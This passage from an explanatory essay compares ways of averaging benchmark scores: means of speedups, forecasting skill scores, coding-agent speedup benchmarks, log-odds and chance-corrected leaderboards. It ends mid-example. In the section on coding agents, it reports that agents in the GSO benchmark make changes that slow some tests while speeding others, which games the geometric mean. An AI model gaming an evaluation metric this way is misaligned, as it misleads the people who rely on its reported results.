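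The rule applies to speedups too, since a speedup is the old run time divided by the new one. In John's example, a new system multiplies the speeds of five programs by 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. If each program takes 100 seconds on the old system, the total falls from 500 seconds to 380, and the overall speedup is 1.32, the harmonic mean of the five. If each takes 100 seconds on the new system instead, the total falls from 905 seconds to 500, and the overall speedup is 1.81, the arithmetic mean. In a third version, the program that slows down takes 1,000 of the original 2,000 seconds, and the overall speedup is only 1.11. The same five ratios can therefore give very different overall speedups, and the run times are needed to determine which is right.

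The geometric mean of the five speedups is 1.52, which matches none of these cases. John concluded that the geometric mean has no useful meaning for a set of programs, because their run times are added, not multiplied.

### SPEC and the case for relative comparison

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes widely used tests of computer speed, is the best-known user of the geometric mean. For its processor benchmarks, SPEC divides a reference machine's run time on each program by the run time of the machine under test, then reports the geometric mean of these ratios. The choice of reference machine doesn't affect how two other machines compare, because its times cancel out.

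SPEC's programs don't represent any particular user's workload, and a program's run time doesn't indicate its importance. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives the example of a server that takes 503 seconds on a test of the Perl programming language and 113 seconds on a video-compression test. Adding up the run times would give the Perl test 4.5 times the weight of the video-compression test, even though it isn't 4.5 times as important.

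SPEC hasn't always explained its choice well. In 1995 it adopted a weighted geometric mean for SPECviewperf, a graphics benchmark that measures frames drawn per second. The weights represent the share of time spent on each test. Licea-Kane writes in *Weighted Geometric Mean Selected for SPECviewperf Composite Numbers* that this mean equals the number of frames per second when the tests run for those shares of the time. This is a mistake, because by John's rule the weighted arithmetic mean gives that number. If a system draws 1 frame per second for 50 seconds and 100 per second for another 50, it draws 5,050 frames in 100 seconds. That is an average of 50.5 frames per second, while the geometric mean of the two speeds is 10.

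Licea-Kane's argument against the arithmetic mean is better. If this system becomes 10% faster on the slow test, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.1%, whereas the same improvement on the fast test raises it by nearly 10%. Either improvement raises the geometric mean by 4.9%, so a manufacturer can't gain more by concentrating on the test that produces the biggest numbers.

Mashey defended SPEC's practice on statistical grounds. If the programs are a sample from a larger population, the summary should estimate the centre of that population, and the best way to do that depends on the shape of the distribution. Speed ratios can't fall below zero but can be very large, so their distribution tends to have a long tail on the right. Mashey proposed that it is roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve. The mean of the logarithms then estimates the centre of that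 curve, and converting it back to an ordinary ratio gives the geometric mean.

*Summarizing performance is no mean feat* (Mashey, 2005) describes the two sides of the dispute as algebraic and statistical approaches. Adding up the times of a known workload is algebra and requires no assumption about a distribution. The statistical approach assumes, among other things, that the programs are representative and that there are enough of them.

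Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, checked the log-normal assumption against SPEC's published results for its 2006 processor benchmark. John, who had earlier rejected the geometric mean, now accepted it for samples of programs if the results were log-normally distributed, but they usually weren't. On the 12 programs that mainly use whole-number arithmetic, the results of only 526 of 2,125 machines (25%) passed the Shapiro–Wilk test for a log-normal distribution, and 17% passed it for a normal one.

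Most of the failures came from one program, libquantum, which simulates quantum mechanics. Compilers had learned to split its work among several processor cores, and the ten highest-ranked machines all had ratios above 600 on it. If a machine has a ratio of 600 on one program and 30 on each of the other eleven, the outlier raises its geometric mean by 28%. When Iqbal and John removed libquantum, more than 97% of the machines passed the test. This supports Mashey only weakly, because a test on 11 numbers detects only large departures from the assumed shape. Iqbal and John recommended treating such outliers separately and publishing a measure of spread next to the mean.

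### Eeckhout's challenge and a reply

The dispute has continued into the 2020s. Eeckhout (2024), in *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, proposed replacing the geometric mean with a harmonic mean of speedups that assumes either equal work or equal time for each program. This mean has the advantage that Smith and John had emphasised, which is that it describes how much faster a specific workload would run.

Nematallah objects that Eeckhout and Smith both assume the programs run back to back, as if they were parts of one long job. That assumption holds for the successive stages of a single program, for which Nematallah also recommends the harmonic mean. But the programs in a benchmark suite are independent, and if they are equally important, doubling the speed of any one of them should count the same.

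Nematallah illustrates this with two programs that execute 1 and 0.2 instructions per clock cycle.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Fast program twice as fast | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Slow program twice as fast | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The arithmetic mean gives more weight to improvements to the fast program, the harmonic mean gives more weight to improvements to the slow one, and the geometric mean weights them equally. Nematallah chooses between them based on what matters to the user. If percentage changes matter, the geometric mean is appropriate. If absolute changes matter, the arithmetic mean is appropriate when the measured quantity is proportional to what the user cares about, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional.

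This defence of the geometric mean doesn't rely on Mashey's statistics. Nematallah argues that the distribution of the ratios matters for estimating a typical value but not for ranking two machines. If so, Iqbal and John's finding is no objection to SPEC's rankings, though it is still a reason not to read SPEC's figure as a typical speedup.

The choice of mean can affect which machine someone buys. Among more than 9,000 machines with published SPEC results, Nematallah found two where one had a slightly higher arithmetic mean but the other had a 19% higher harmonic mean.

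Nematallah's argument assumes that equal percentages deserve equal credit, which is a value judgement that can't be proved mathematically. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) gives an example where this assumption is plainly wrong. One program lasts three days and becomes 1.05 times as fast, while another lasts three seconds and becomes 3 times as fast. The geometric mean of the speedups is 1.77, but running each program once takes about 5% less time in total. Anyone who knows the workload should therefore use total time, or a harmonic mean with the right weights. The geometric mean is defensible when nobody knows the workload and the aim is to compare systems in relative terms. Even then, doubling one program's speed fully offsets halving another's.

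### Forecasting errors

Errors in forecasting suit the geometric mean better than run times do, because a sum of errors in electricity demand, hospital admissions and shop sales means nothing. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, combine 100 forecasting tasks from seven fields. They divide a model's error on each task by that of a simple baseline called Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, such as last Monday's sales for this Monday. If ri is this ratio on task i, the skill score is

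1 − (r1 × r2 × … × r100)^(1/100)

A score of 0 means the model is no better than the baseline on average, and a negative score means it is worse. For example, if a model's ratios on four tasks are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 2, their product is 0.72, its fourth root is 0.92, and the skill score is 0.08, or 8%. The ratios of 0.5 and 2 cancel out. The arithmetic mean of the four ratios is 1.05, which would make the model 5% worse than the baseline.

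Before averaging, Shchur and colleagues limit every ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100. Without a lower limit, one task with an error of zero would make the whole product zero and give the model a perfect score, however badly it did on the other 99. With the limits, a single task can lower the geometric mean by at most 4.5% or raise it by at most 4.7%, compared with tying the baseline on that task. The limits also keep the skill score between −99 and 0.99.

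Fleming and Wallace wanted the geometric mean because its ranking doesn't depend on the baseline. Shchur and colleagues note that, with clipping, this holds only if no ratio goes beyond the limits. Suppose model A has ratios of 0.001 and 1 on two tasks, and model B has 0.01 and 0.5. A has the lower geometric mean, but clipping raises its 0.001 to 0.01, and B wins. If a different baseline has a tenth of the error on the first task, the ratios there become 0.01 and 0.1, no ratio is clipped, and A wins. Such extreme ratios should be rare in forecasting, where even a good model's error is seldom as low as a hundredth of the baseline's.

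If a model crashes or runs out of time, Shchur and colleagues use the baseline's error instead, so the ratio is 1. This avoids an arbitrary penalty, but a model that would have done worse than the baseline on a task gets a better score by failing to finish. They also report how often each model beats the others, which depends only on how the errors rank.

### Speedups by coding agents

In several recent benchmarks, AI agents try to make existing programs run faster, and the speedups can vary far more than forecasting errors do. An agent may find no improvement in most programs but replace a slow algorithm in another. The table below shows ten tasks, nine of which have a speedup of exactly 1.

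| Speedup on the tenth task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 10.90 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 1,000.90 | 2.51 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 (100 times slower) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

If one of ten equally fast programs becomes 100 times faster, the arithmetic mean of their speeds grows almost 11-fold, the geometric mean rises by 58% and the harmonic mean rises by 11%. Even if that program became infinitely fast, the harmonic mean would hardly rise further, because the other nine would still take as long as before. Nematallah points out that the arithmetic mean has the opposite limit, since lowering one of ten equal values can't reduce it by more than 10%. The harmonic mean resists only high outliers, since a single 100-fold slowdown cuts it by 91%.

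That asymmetry is useful if an agent might damage some uses of a program to speed up others. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, give agents 102 optimisation tasks from real software projects, each with several speed tests. If a change makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another a tenth as fast, the geometric mean of the speedups (1,000 and 0.1) is 10. But if the two tests originally took equally long, together they now take five times as long. The harmonic mean, 0.2, reflects this slowdown. Shetty and colleagues report that agents do make such changes, and can thereby "game" the geometric mean.

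The benchmark uses the harmonic mean only within a task, to compare the agent's version of the program with a human expert's. The agent succeeds if its version is correct and its harmonic-mean speedup over the expert's version is at least 0.95. The overall score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds, so a large speedup on one task can't make up for failures on others. AlgoTune (2025), which asks models to speed up numerical algorithms, instead takes the harmonic mean across tasks.

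Without a natural reference, the harmonic mean can make each of two models look slower than the other. Suppose model A's program is twice as fast as model B's on one task and half as fast on another. The harmonic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 0.8 whichever model is the reference, so each looks 20% slower. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of AI-written bug fixes, compares models in pairs and uses the geometric mean, which is 1 in both directions. It says that related work uses the harmonic mean because it compares models with a fixed expert solution. Using different means in these two cases is sensible, because nobody needs to reverse a comparison with a fixed reference.

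KernelBench, a test of writing fast programs for graphics chips, reports fast_p instead of an average speedup. This is the share of tasks on which a model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. With p = 2, speedups of 2.1 and 100 count the same, and a speedup of 1.9 doesn't count. *AscendGYM* (2026), a similar benchmark for Ascend AI chips, reports both fast_p and a geometric mean. If a model finds no improvement, the original program stays in place and the speedup is 1, so a failure can't reduce the geometric mean to zero.

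The choice of average determines first place in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 scientific programs. It ranks 16 agents by the average share of the original run time that they save. A correct program scores 50% if it is twice as fast as the original, 90% if it is 10 times as fast and 99% if it is 100 times as fast. Incorrect programs and those that are no faster score zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first with 67.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 59.4%. By geometric mean speedup, with failures counted as 1, Opus leads Sonnet by 3.94 to 3.83, and Kimi K3 moves from seventh place to third.

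The average saving is closely related to the harmonic mean. A program's new run time, as a share of the old one, is 1 minus the saving, and it is also the reciprocal of the speedup. If failures count as a speedup of 1, then

harmonic mean speedup = 1/(1 − average saving)

This gives about 3.1 for Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus. The harmonic mean always ranks agents in the same order as the average saving. Both measure how much time an agent would save if every original program ran for equally long. Sonnet is clearly better on such a workload.

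Part of Opus's deficit arose because its provider's safety system stopped three of its runs, which Liu and colleagues counted as failures. On the other 29 tasks, Opus saved 65.6% of the run time, and the published figures imply a geometric mean speedup of about 4.5.

Opus's lead on the geometric mean is also fragile. With 32 tasks, changing the speedup on a single task by a factor of about 2.5 is enough to close the gap between 3.94 and 3.83. If Opus had made one program 40 times as fast instead of 100 times, it would have lost the lead, although that program's run time would have differed by only 1.5% of the original.

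## Whether a geometric mean corrects for unequal headroom

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas run times and forecasting errors have no upper limit. This ceiling gives tasks with more headroom extra influence on the task mean. Zhai and colleagues tried a geometric mean for this reason, and Dehghani and colleagues later presented it as a remedy. Neither paper explains why it should work, and with accuracies it tends to make the imbalance worse.

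The complaint about the task mean is reasonable. Gordienko and colleagues worked out that the easiest way for a developer to push a model into first place under the task mean is to train it on the tasks with the largest possible gains. If the model's mean trails by one point on a ten-task benchmark, it needs ten more points across the tasks to catch up. A single task with plenty of headroom could supply all ten, but a task where the model already scores 95% could not.

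A geometric mean makes the effect of unequal headroom worse. It averages the logarithms of the scores, and the derivative of ln s is 1/s, so a one-point gain counts for more when the score s is low. Going from 10% to 11% adds 0.095 to the logarithm, while going from 90% to 91% adds 0.011. Tasks with low scores also have the most headroom, so the geometric mean gives extra weight to the tasks that the task mean already favours.

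*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, uses the same derivative to justify combining three video-quality scores with a geometric mean. A given improvement raises the mean most when it is made to the lowest score. That is a coherent reason to choose a geometric mean, but it is unrelated to reducing the influence of tasks with a lot of headroom.

VTAB's results with 1,000 labelled examples per task show the size of the effect. On Sun397, which has 397 scene classes, the 18 methods score between 2.7 and 34.5. On Camelyon they score between 65.9 and 82.1. Sun397's range is 31.8 points, about twice Camelyon's 16.2. On a logarithmic scale, Sun397's range is ln(34.5/2.7) = 2.55, almost 12 times Camelyon's ln(82.1/65.9) = 0.22.

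EuroSAT, a satellite-image task with a chance level of 10%, is a better example of a ceiling than Camelyon, whose 50% chance level narrows the range of scores from below. The six supervised and semi-supervised methods score between 94.9 and 95.9 on EuroSAT, and between 24.9 and 34.5 on Sun397.

| Scale | Sun397's range divided by Camelyon's (18 methods) | Sun397's range divided by EuroSAT's (6 methods) |
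|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in points | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | 11.6 | 31 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds | 3.4 | 2.0 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the two tasks had equally wide ranges. In both comparisons, the logarithm of accuracy gives the ratio furthest from 1. The logarithm of the error rate gives the closest, but it overcorrects, so the easier task has the wider range. Log-odds, the logarithm of accuracy divided by error rate, reduce the imbalance in the comparison with EuroSAT but increase it in the one with Camelyon.

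### When taking logarithms does even out the tasks

Taking logarithms equalises the spread of scores on two tasks when the spread grows in proportion to the average score. If models score between 2 and 4 on one task and between 20 and 40 on another, the second range is ten times as wide in points, but both ranges are ln 2 wide on a logarithmic scale.

A configuration that uses twice as much energy as another on short tests tends to use about twice as much on long ones. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, replacing the plain sum with a geometric mean brings each test component's share of the variation to 9–20%, fairly close to the equal share of 14%. The same study uses an arithmetic mean for its accuracy scores. Even for energy, choosing between the sum and the geometric mean barely affects the order of the models, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.985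 between the two rankings.

Accuracies can meet the condition too, but only when the ceiling isn't what limits the spread. Scores on Pets run from 7.4 to 89.1, a range in points 2.6 times as wide as that of Sun397. On the logarithmic scale the ranges are almost identical, at 2.49 for Pets and 2.55 for Sun397, because both tasks have weak methods near the bottom of the scale and the best score on each is about 12 times the worst. The geometric mean therefore corrects for scores bunched near the floor, not for a lack of headroom near the ceiling.

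### Accuracy or error rate

People can report the same result as 98% accuracy or a 2% error rate. This choice doesn't affect which model wins under an arithmetic mean, because the mean error rate is always 100 minus the mean accuracy, but it can change the winner under a geometric mean. Suppose model A scores 98 and 50 on two tasks, and model B scores 90 and 56. Model B has the higher geometric mean accuracy (71.0 against 70.0), but model A has the lower geometric mean error rate (10.0 against 21.0).

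| | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracies | 98, 50 | 90, 56 | |
| Error rates | 2, 50 | 10, 44 | |
| Task mean | 74.0 | 73.0 | A |
| Geometric mean of accuracies | 70.0 | 71.0 | B |
| Geometric mean of error rates (lower is better) | 10.0 | 21.0 | A |

On the first task, A's accuracy is 1.09 times B's, but B makes five times as many errors. On the second, B's accuracy is 1.12 times A's, and A makes 1.14 times as many errors. B's advantage on the second task is therefore slightly larger than A's on the first when we compare accuracies, but far smaller when we compare errors.

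This also happens with VTAB's published scores. The table below compares Rotation with BigBiGAN, the two mid-ranked methods whose order depended on how the tasks were grouped. It also compares two top-ranked methods that add a second training exercise to pre-training with labels, one using rotated images and the other an exercise called Exemplar.

| Summary | Rotation or BigBiGAN | Labels with rotated images or labels with Exemplar |
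|---|---|---|
| Task mean | Rotation, by 0.46 points | Rotated images, by 0.59 points |
| Geometric mean of accuracies | BigBiGAN, by 2.0% | Exemplar, by 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of error rates | Rotation, with a mean 4.0% lower | Rotated images, with a mean 7.0% lower |
| Mean log-odds | Rotation, by 0.02 | Rotated images, by 0.07 |

BigBiGAN has a higher geometric mean of accuracies than Rotation only because of Sun397, where it scores 20.3 to Rotation's 11.0. Without that task, Rotation would lead by 1.4%. Sun397 is the task with the most headroom, and the geometric mean was supposed to limit its influence.

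In the other pair, the Exemplar version ranks first among all 18 methods on the geometric mean of accuracies, largely because it does better on two tasks with low scores, judging the direction a toy is facing (35.9 to 30.6) and the height of the camera (39.2 to 32.8). Averaging error rates instead puts the other method ahead, and more than half of its net lead comes from dSprites location, where it scores 92.5 to Exemplar's 83.0 and so makes fewer than half as many errors. A lead of 0.3% is too small to take seriously, particularly as each score is the median of only three runs. Across the table, the ranking by geometric mean of accuracies stays close to the ranking by task mean.

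#### Why the 1986 theorem doesn't help

Shavrina and Malykh recommend the geometric mean for benchmarks of language understanding, and cite Fleming and Wallace in support of using it for "normalized values and percentages". But Fleming and Wallace's theorem gives no reason to prefer accuracies over error rates, or the reverse. It requires an average to behave consistently when someone multiplies the scores on a task by a constant, as happens when the reference machine changes. Replacing an accuracy s with the error rate 1 − s is neither multiplication by a constant nor inversion. The geometric mean therefore gives consistent results for run times and speeds, which are inverses of each other, but not necessarily for accuracies and error rates.

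The theorem applies equally well to accuracies and error rates, and it leads to the geometric mean of whichever one starts with. Percentages of correct answers also already share a unit, so there is no arbitrary reference machine to correct for.

Shavrina and Malykh's data show how much a geometric mean depends on whether it is calculated from scores or error rates. The human results they list for SuperGLUE include two scores of 100, which are error rates of zero. The geometric mean of the human error rates would therefore also be zero, and humans would beat every model that has no perfect score on any task. The human score of 66.85 on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task on which the model DeBERTa scores 75.95, would not affect this result.

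#### How often the two disagree

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they compare a treatment's effect on two groups of patients. The treatment might seem to help men more if they compare death rates, but women more if they compare survival rates. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, showed that the two comparisons disagree one time in six if all four rates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The same inequalities apply to two models on two tasks, with accuracy in place of survival and error in place of death.

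They also proved that if the two comparisons agree, the differences in rates and the ratios of odds agree with them. For benchmarks, this means that if the geometric means of accuracies and error rates favour the same model on two tasks, so do the task mean and the mean log-odds. The case of the task mean takes only a few lines. Let A's accuracies be a1 and a2, and B's be b1 and b2, as fractions. If both geometric means favour A, then

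a1a2 > b1b2 and (1 − a1)(1 − a2) < (1 − b1)(1 − b2)

Multiplying out the second inequality and rearranging gives

(a1 + a2) − (b1 + b2) > a1a2 − b1b2

The right-hand side is positive by the first inequality, so A also has the higher task mean.

With three tasks, this no longer holds for the task mean. If A scores 99, 5 and 40, and B scores 95, 1 and 50, then A wins on both geometric means, but B has the higher task mean, 48.7 to 48. The one-in-six figure also doesn't apply to real leaderboards, because two models' scores on the same task are usually close together and aren't independent.

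### Averaging log-odds

If it shouldn't matter whether people report accuracy or error, one solution is to average the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Swapping accuracy and error only changes the sign, so the order of the models stays the same. The mean log-odds also combine the two geometric means:

mean log-odds = ln(geometric mean of accuracies/geometric mean of error rates)

In the two-task example this is ln(70/10) = 1.95 for A and ln(71/21) = 1.22 for B.

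In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) averaged log-odds to compare 16 image-recognition networks across 12 datasets. They objected to plain accuracies because a gain of one point means something different at 50% and at 99%. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. A network that doubles its odds goes from 50% to 66.7% on a hard dataset, from 90% to 94.7% on an easier one and from 99% to 99.5% on a nearly solved one. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) adopted the same method for the same reason.

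Log-odds suited this research because Kornblith and colleagues wanted to fit statistical models in which a network's quality and a dataset's difficulty add up. Plain accuracies can't add up this way near the ceiling, because a network that is ten points better on average can't be ten points better on a dataset where the other network already scores 95%. This is a good reason to analyse accuracies as log-odds, but it doesn't follow that a leaderboard should score gains in the same way.

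People who combine probability forecasts have arrived at the same scale for a different reason. A comment on the LessWrong post *aggregating forecasts* gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 89.0%, but the geometric mean of their chances of no rain is 4.5%, so the two don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of no rain. The post later notes that rescaling 89.0 and 4.5 to add up to 100% gives the same answer.

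The same rescaling turns mean log-odds back into a percentage. For A in the two-task example, it gives 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5%. This is hard to interpret, since A answers 74% of the questions correctly if both tasks have the same number of questions. A would have the same mean log-odds if it scored 87.5% on both tasks, but few leaderboard readers want to know that. The plain mean also treats accuracy and error alike, and it is easy to understand.

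A more serious fault is that log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. With the full datasets, the 14 VTAB methods that tie at 100.0 on dSprites location would all have infinite mean log-odds, so the overall score couldn't rank them even though they differ on other tasks. Rounding adds to the problem, because a published 100.0 may be anything from 99.95 upwards.

A common repair is to add half a question to both the number of correct answers and the number of errors. A perfect result on SuperGLUE's 146 pronoun questions then has log-odds of ln(146.5/0.5), or 5.7, while a perfect result on 10,000 questions has log-odds of 9.9. The score for a perfect result therefore depends on the number of questions in the test. The last question also still has a large effect, since going from 145 to 146 correct answers adds 1.1 to the log-odds, about 40 times as much as going from 73 to 74.

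### From 98% to 99%

Many established tests are now nearly solved, so the choice of scale matters mainly for scores near the top. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are close to the highest anyone has achieved and too close together to distinguish reliably.

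Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. For a score s on n questions, the usual standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the analysis. A test of 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If the first model scores 95% on such a test and the fifth 93%, the index is 0.70, just high enough for the "high" category. With the real number of questions, the gap would be six standard errors and the index practically zero. When the team used the real numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though their order remained similar. The count of 29 is therefore much less certain than the finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others.

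Developers often leave nearly solved tests out of their reports. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Indian models show their strongest results on those two tests. The paper cautions that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since developers may also omit a test for cost or strategic reasons.

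If the test stays in the suite, somebody has to decide how much a gain from 98% to 99% should count. It is one more correct answer per hundred, but it also halves the errors. The table shows how much a model scoring 50% on another task would have to improve on that task for an equal gain in its overall score.

| Summary | Equivalent gain on a task at 50% |
|---|---|
| Task mean | 50% to 51% |
| Geometric mean of accuracies | 50% to 50.5% |
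| Geometric mean of error rates | 50% to 75% |
| Mean log-odds | 50% to 66.9% |

The geometric mean of accuracies weights gains near the top of a task's accuracy range even less than the task mean does, so using it to help tasks with little headroom has the opposite effect.

#### The case for counting halved errors

For a buyer who counts completed jobs, a one-point gain is worth the same at 98% as at 50%, because it means ten more jobs in every thousand.

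Halving the error rate matters more when a job has many steps and fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, a model with 98% accuracy per step completes a 50-step job 36% of the time, and a model with 99% accuracy completes it 61% of the time. An improvement from 50% to 51% per step would make no practical difference, because both models would almost always fail. But errors in real work are rarely independent, so if people care about long jobs, it is better to test models on long jobs than to infer the results from transformed single-step scores.

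Another argument is that the best scale depends on how a change affects a model's answers. Suppose a new training method fixes one in five of a model's mistakes on every task. Each error rate is multiplied by 0.8, so the logarithm of the error rate improves by the same amount on every task. Accuracy, however, rises by 10 points on a task where the model scored 50% and by only 0.4 points where it scored 98%. If a change instead spoils one in five correct answers on every task, each accuracy is multiplied by 0.8, and the logarithm of accuracy is the better scale.

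This reasoning comes from medicine. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) traces it to a 1958 article by Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, about whether to compare treatments by deaths or by survivals. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), named after that article, gives biological assumptions under which the ratio of death rates is stable across groups of patients when a treatment lowers the risk of death, and the ratio of survival rates is stable when it raises that risk. The analogy works best for two versions of the same model. Two models from different developers each get some questions right that the other gets wrong, so there is no particular reason to expect either ratio to be stable.

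#### Noise and wrong answer keys

On a test with 500 questions, the difference between 98% and 99% is five answers. That is about 1.3 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent, so it could easily be luck. Changing the scale changes how much of this noise gets into the overall score, but it doesn't make the comparison more reliable. In percentage points, the standard error is 0.6 for a score of 98% and 2.2 for a score of 50%, so the nearly solved task adds the least noise to a mean across tasks. In log-odds, the standard errors are 0.32 and 0.09, so the same task adds the most.

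Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If ten of the 500 official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that gives the same answers but reproduces five of the wrong ones, perhaps because they were in its training data, scores 99%. In the mean log-odds, that difference would count as much as an improvement from 50% to 66.9% on another task.

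Faulty labels account for a large part of the remaining errors on many older tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that they caused more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks it examined. It also found genuine failures, and proposed "platinum" benchmarks, which people check carefully enough that a model could score 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% on such a test can mean that a model fails half as often, but on an unchecked test it is safer to count it as a gain of one point.

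#### Compromises and other sources of information

The Visual Decathlon, a set of ten image-recognition tasks, gives generous credit for reducing errors without using a logarithm. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, award points on each task according to the model's error rate E and a baseline error rate Emax. With the standard settings, which *Multi-Domain Learning with Modulation Adapters* (2023) describes, the formula is

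points = 1,000 × (1 − E/Emax)²

Emax is twice the error rate of a reference model trained fully on that task, and models with a higher error rate than Emax get zero. Matching the reference therefore always earns 250 points, and halving its error rate earns 562.5. If the reference scores 98%, going from 98% to 99% adds 312.5 points. If the reference scores 50%, going from 50% to 51% adds about 10. The ratio between those gains is even larger than with log-odds, but a perfect result earns 1,000 points instead of an infinite number. Noise and faulty labels can still distort the score, since five questions out of 500 can change it by more than the 250 points earned for matching the reference.

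Stretching the scale can't add information about models that answer almost every question correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for that information in the correct answers, by having a judge compare two models' solutions to the same solved question. The judgements helped predict the capabilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. Their advantage over the baseline shrank when the study counted a question as solved only if more of the strongest reference models had answered it correctly. The stricter rule removes questions that weaker models sometimes fail, and those may be the ones where strong and weak correct solutions are easiest to tell apart.

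## Putting tasks on a common scale before averaging

Log-odds bend the scale, so the value of a point depends on where in the range it falls. Several simpler methods only shift and stretch the scale. They subtract one number from every score on a task, divide by another, and then take the arithmetic mean across tasks. For a score s between 0 and 1, the main ones are:

| Method | Rescaled score | Can a new model change old scores? |
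|---|---|---|
| Chance correction | (s − chance level)/(1 − chance level) | No |
| Min-max | (s − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score) | Yes, if it sets a new high or low |
| Z-score | (s − mean score)/(standard deviation of the scores) | Yes |
| Gain over a baseline | (s − baseline's score)/(baseline's score) | No |

Only the division can change the order of the models, because it rescales the gaps between their scores on each task. Each method therefore weights a task in proportion to one over its divisor.

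### Chance correction

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability b of guessing right. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)b, and solving for k gives

k = (s − b)/(1 − b)

If scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2 on a two-choice task and (0.6 − 0.25)/0.75 ≈ 0.47 on a four-choice task. The same raw score can therefore mean that a model answered a fifth of the questions without guessing, or almost half of them. These are rough estimates, since models also rule out some options before guessing, or choose a plausible wrong answer.

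Correcting for chance doubles every gap between scores on a two-choice task, adds a third to every gap on a four-choice task and doesn't change the gaps on tasks with open answers. In VTAB, the 18 methods' scores on Pets cover a range five times as wide as their scores on Camelyon, the two-choice task, but only 2.6 times as wide after the correction. The correction does almost nothing to spread out scores on tasks where they are near the maximum. The six methods that scored within a point of each other on EuroSAT are still only 1.1 points apart.

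Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted the correction for guessing in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives an example from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with three subtasks. Scores of 70% with two answer choices, 40% with five and 60% with three become 40, 25 and 40, so their mean falls from 56.7 to 35.

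Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* acknowledges that the correction changes the benchmarks' weights, and illustrates how it can change the winner. Model A scores 0 on an open-answer task and 52 on a two-choice task, while Model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw mean, 26 to 25. The formula converts A's 52 to 4. B's 40 is below chance and would become −20, but the leaderboard replaces negative scores with 0. The corrected means are 2 for A and 5 for B, so B wins.

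B wins only because of the cut-off at 0. Without it, B's mean would be −5 and A would lead by more than before. Hugging Face's reason for the cut-off is that 40 is just an unlucky random score, so B shouldn't lose to a model that guessed with better luck. That is sensible, but the cut-off raises below-chance scores to 0 and leaves lucky scores unchanged, which inflates the average for guessing. On a two-choice test with 100 questions, a model that guesses every answer would average about 4 corrected points instead of 0.

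The correction also requires the right chance level. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nominally has ten options per question, so the leaderboard used a chance level of 10%. The user ekurtic pointed out on the leaderboard's forum, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options. If those all had four, random guessing would score about 12.5%, or almost 3 points after correction instead of zero. ekurtic proposed correcting each question by its own number of options. The leaderboard's team agreed, but later closed the thread for inactivity.

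Another user, zelk12, asked the team in *Suggestion* for an average that resists outliers. The team kept the arithmetic mean of the corrected scores because it is simple and widely understood, and added that the correction already reduces the effect of outliers. The second reason is weaker, because accuracy can't exceed 100 even without the correction, so the correction doesn't limit extreme scores. It does bring the narrow score ranges of multiple-choice tasks closer to those of tasks with open answers.

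### Min-max and z-scores

Min-max scaling gives the best model on each task a 1 and the worst a 0. Z-scores express each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the models' average. Both methods also work for tasks without a chance level or a maximum score. But *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results no longer have an absolute meaning. A min-max score of 1 could be a raw score of 95% or 12%.

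They also depend on which models are in the table. In this example, a weak model, D, joins a leaderboard of models A, B and C.

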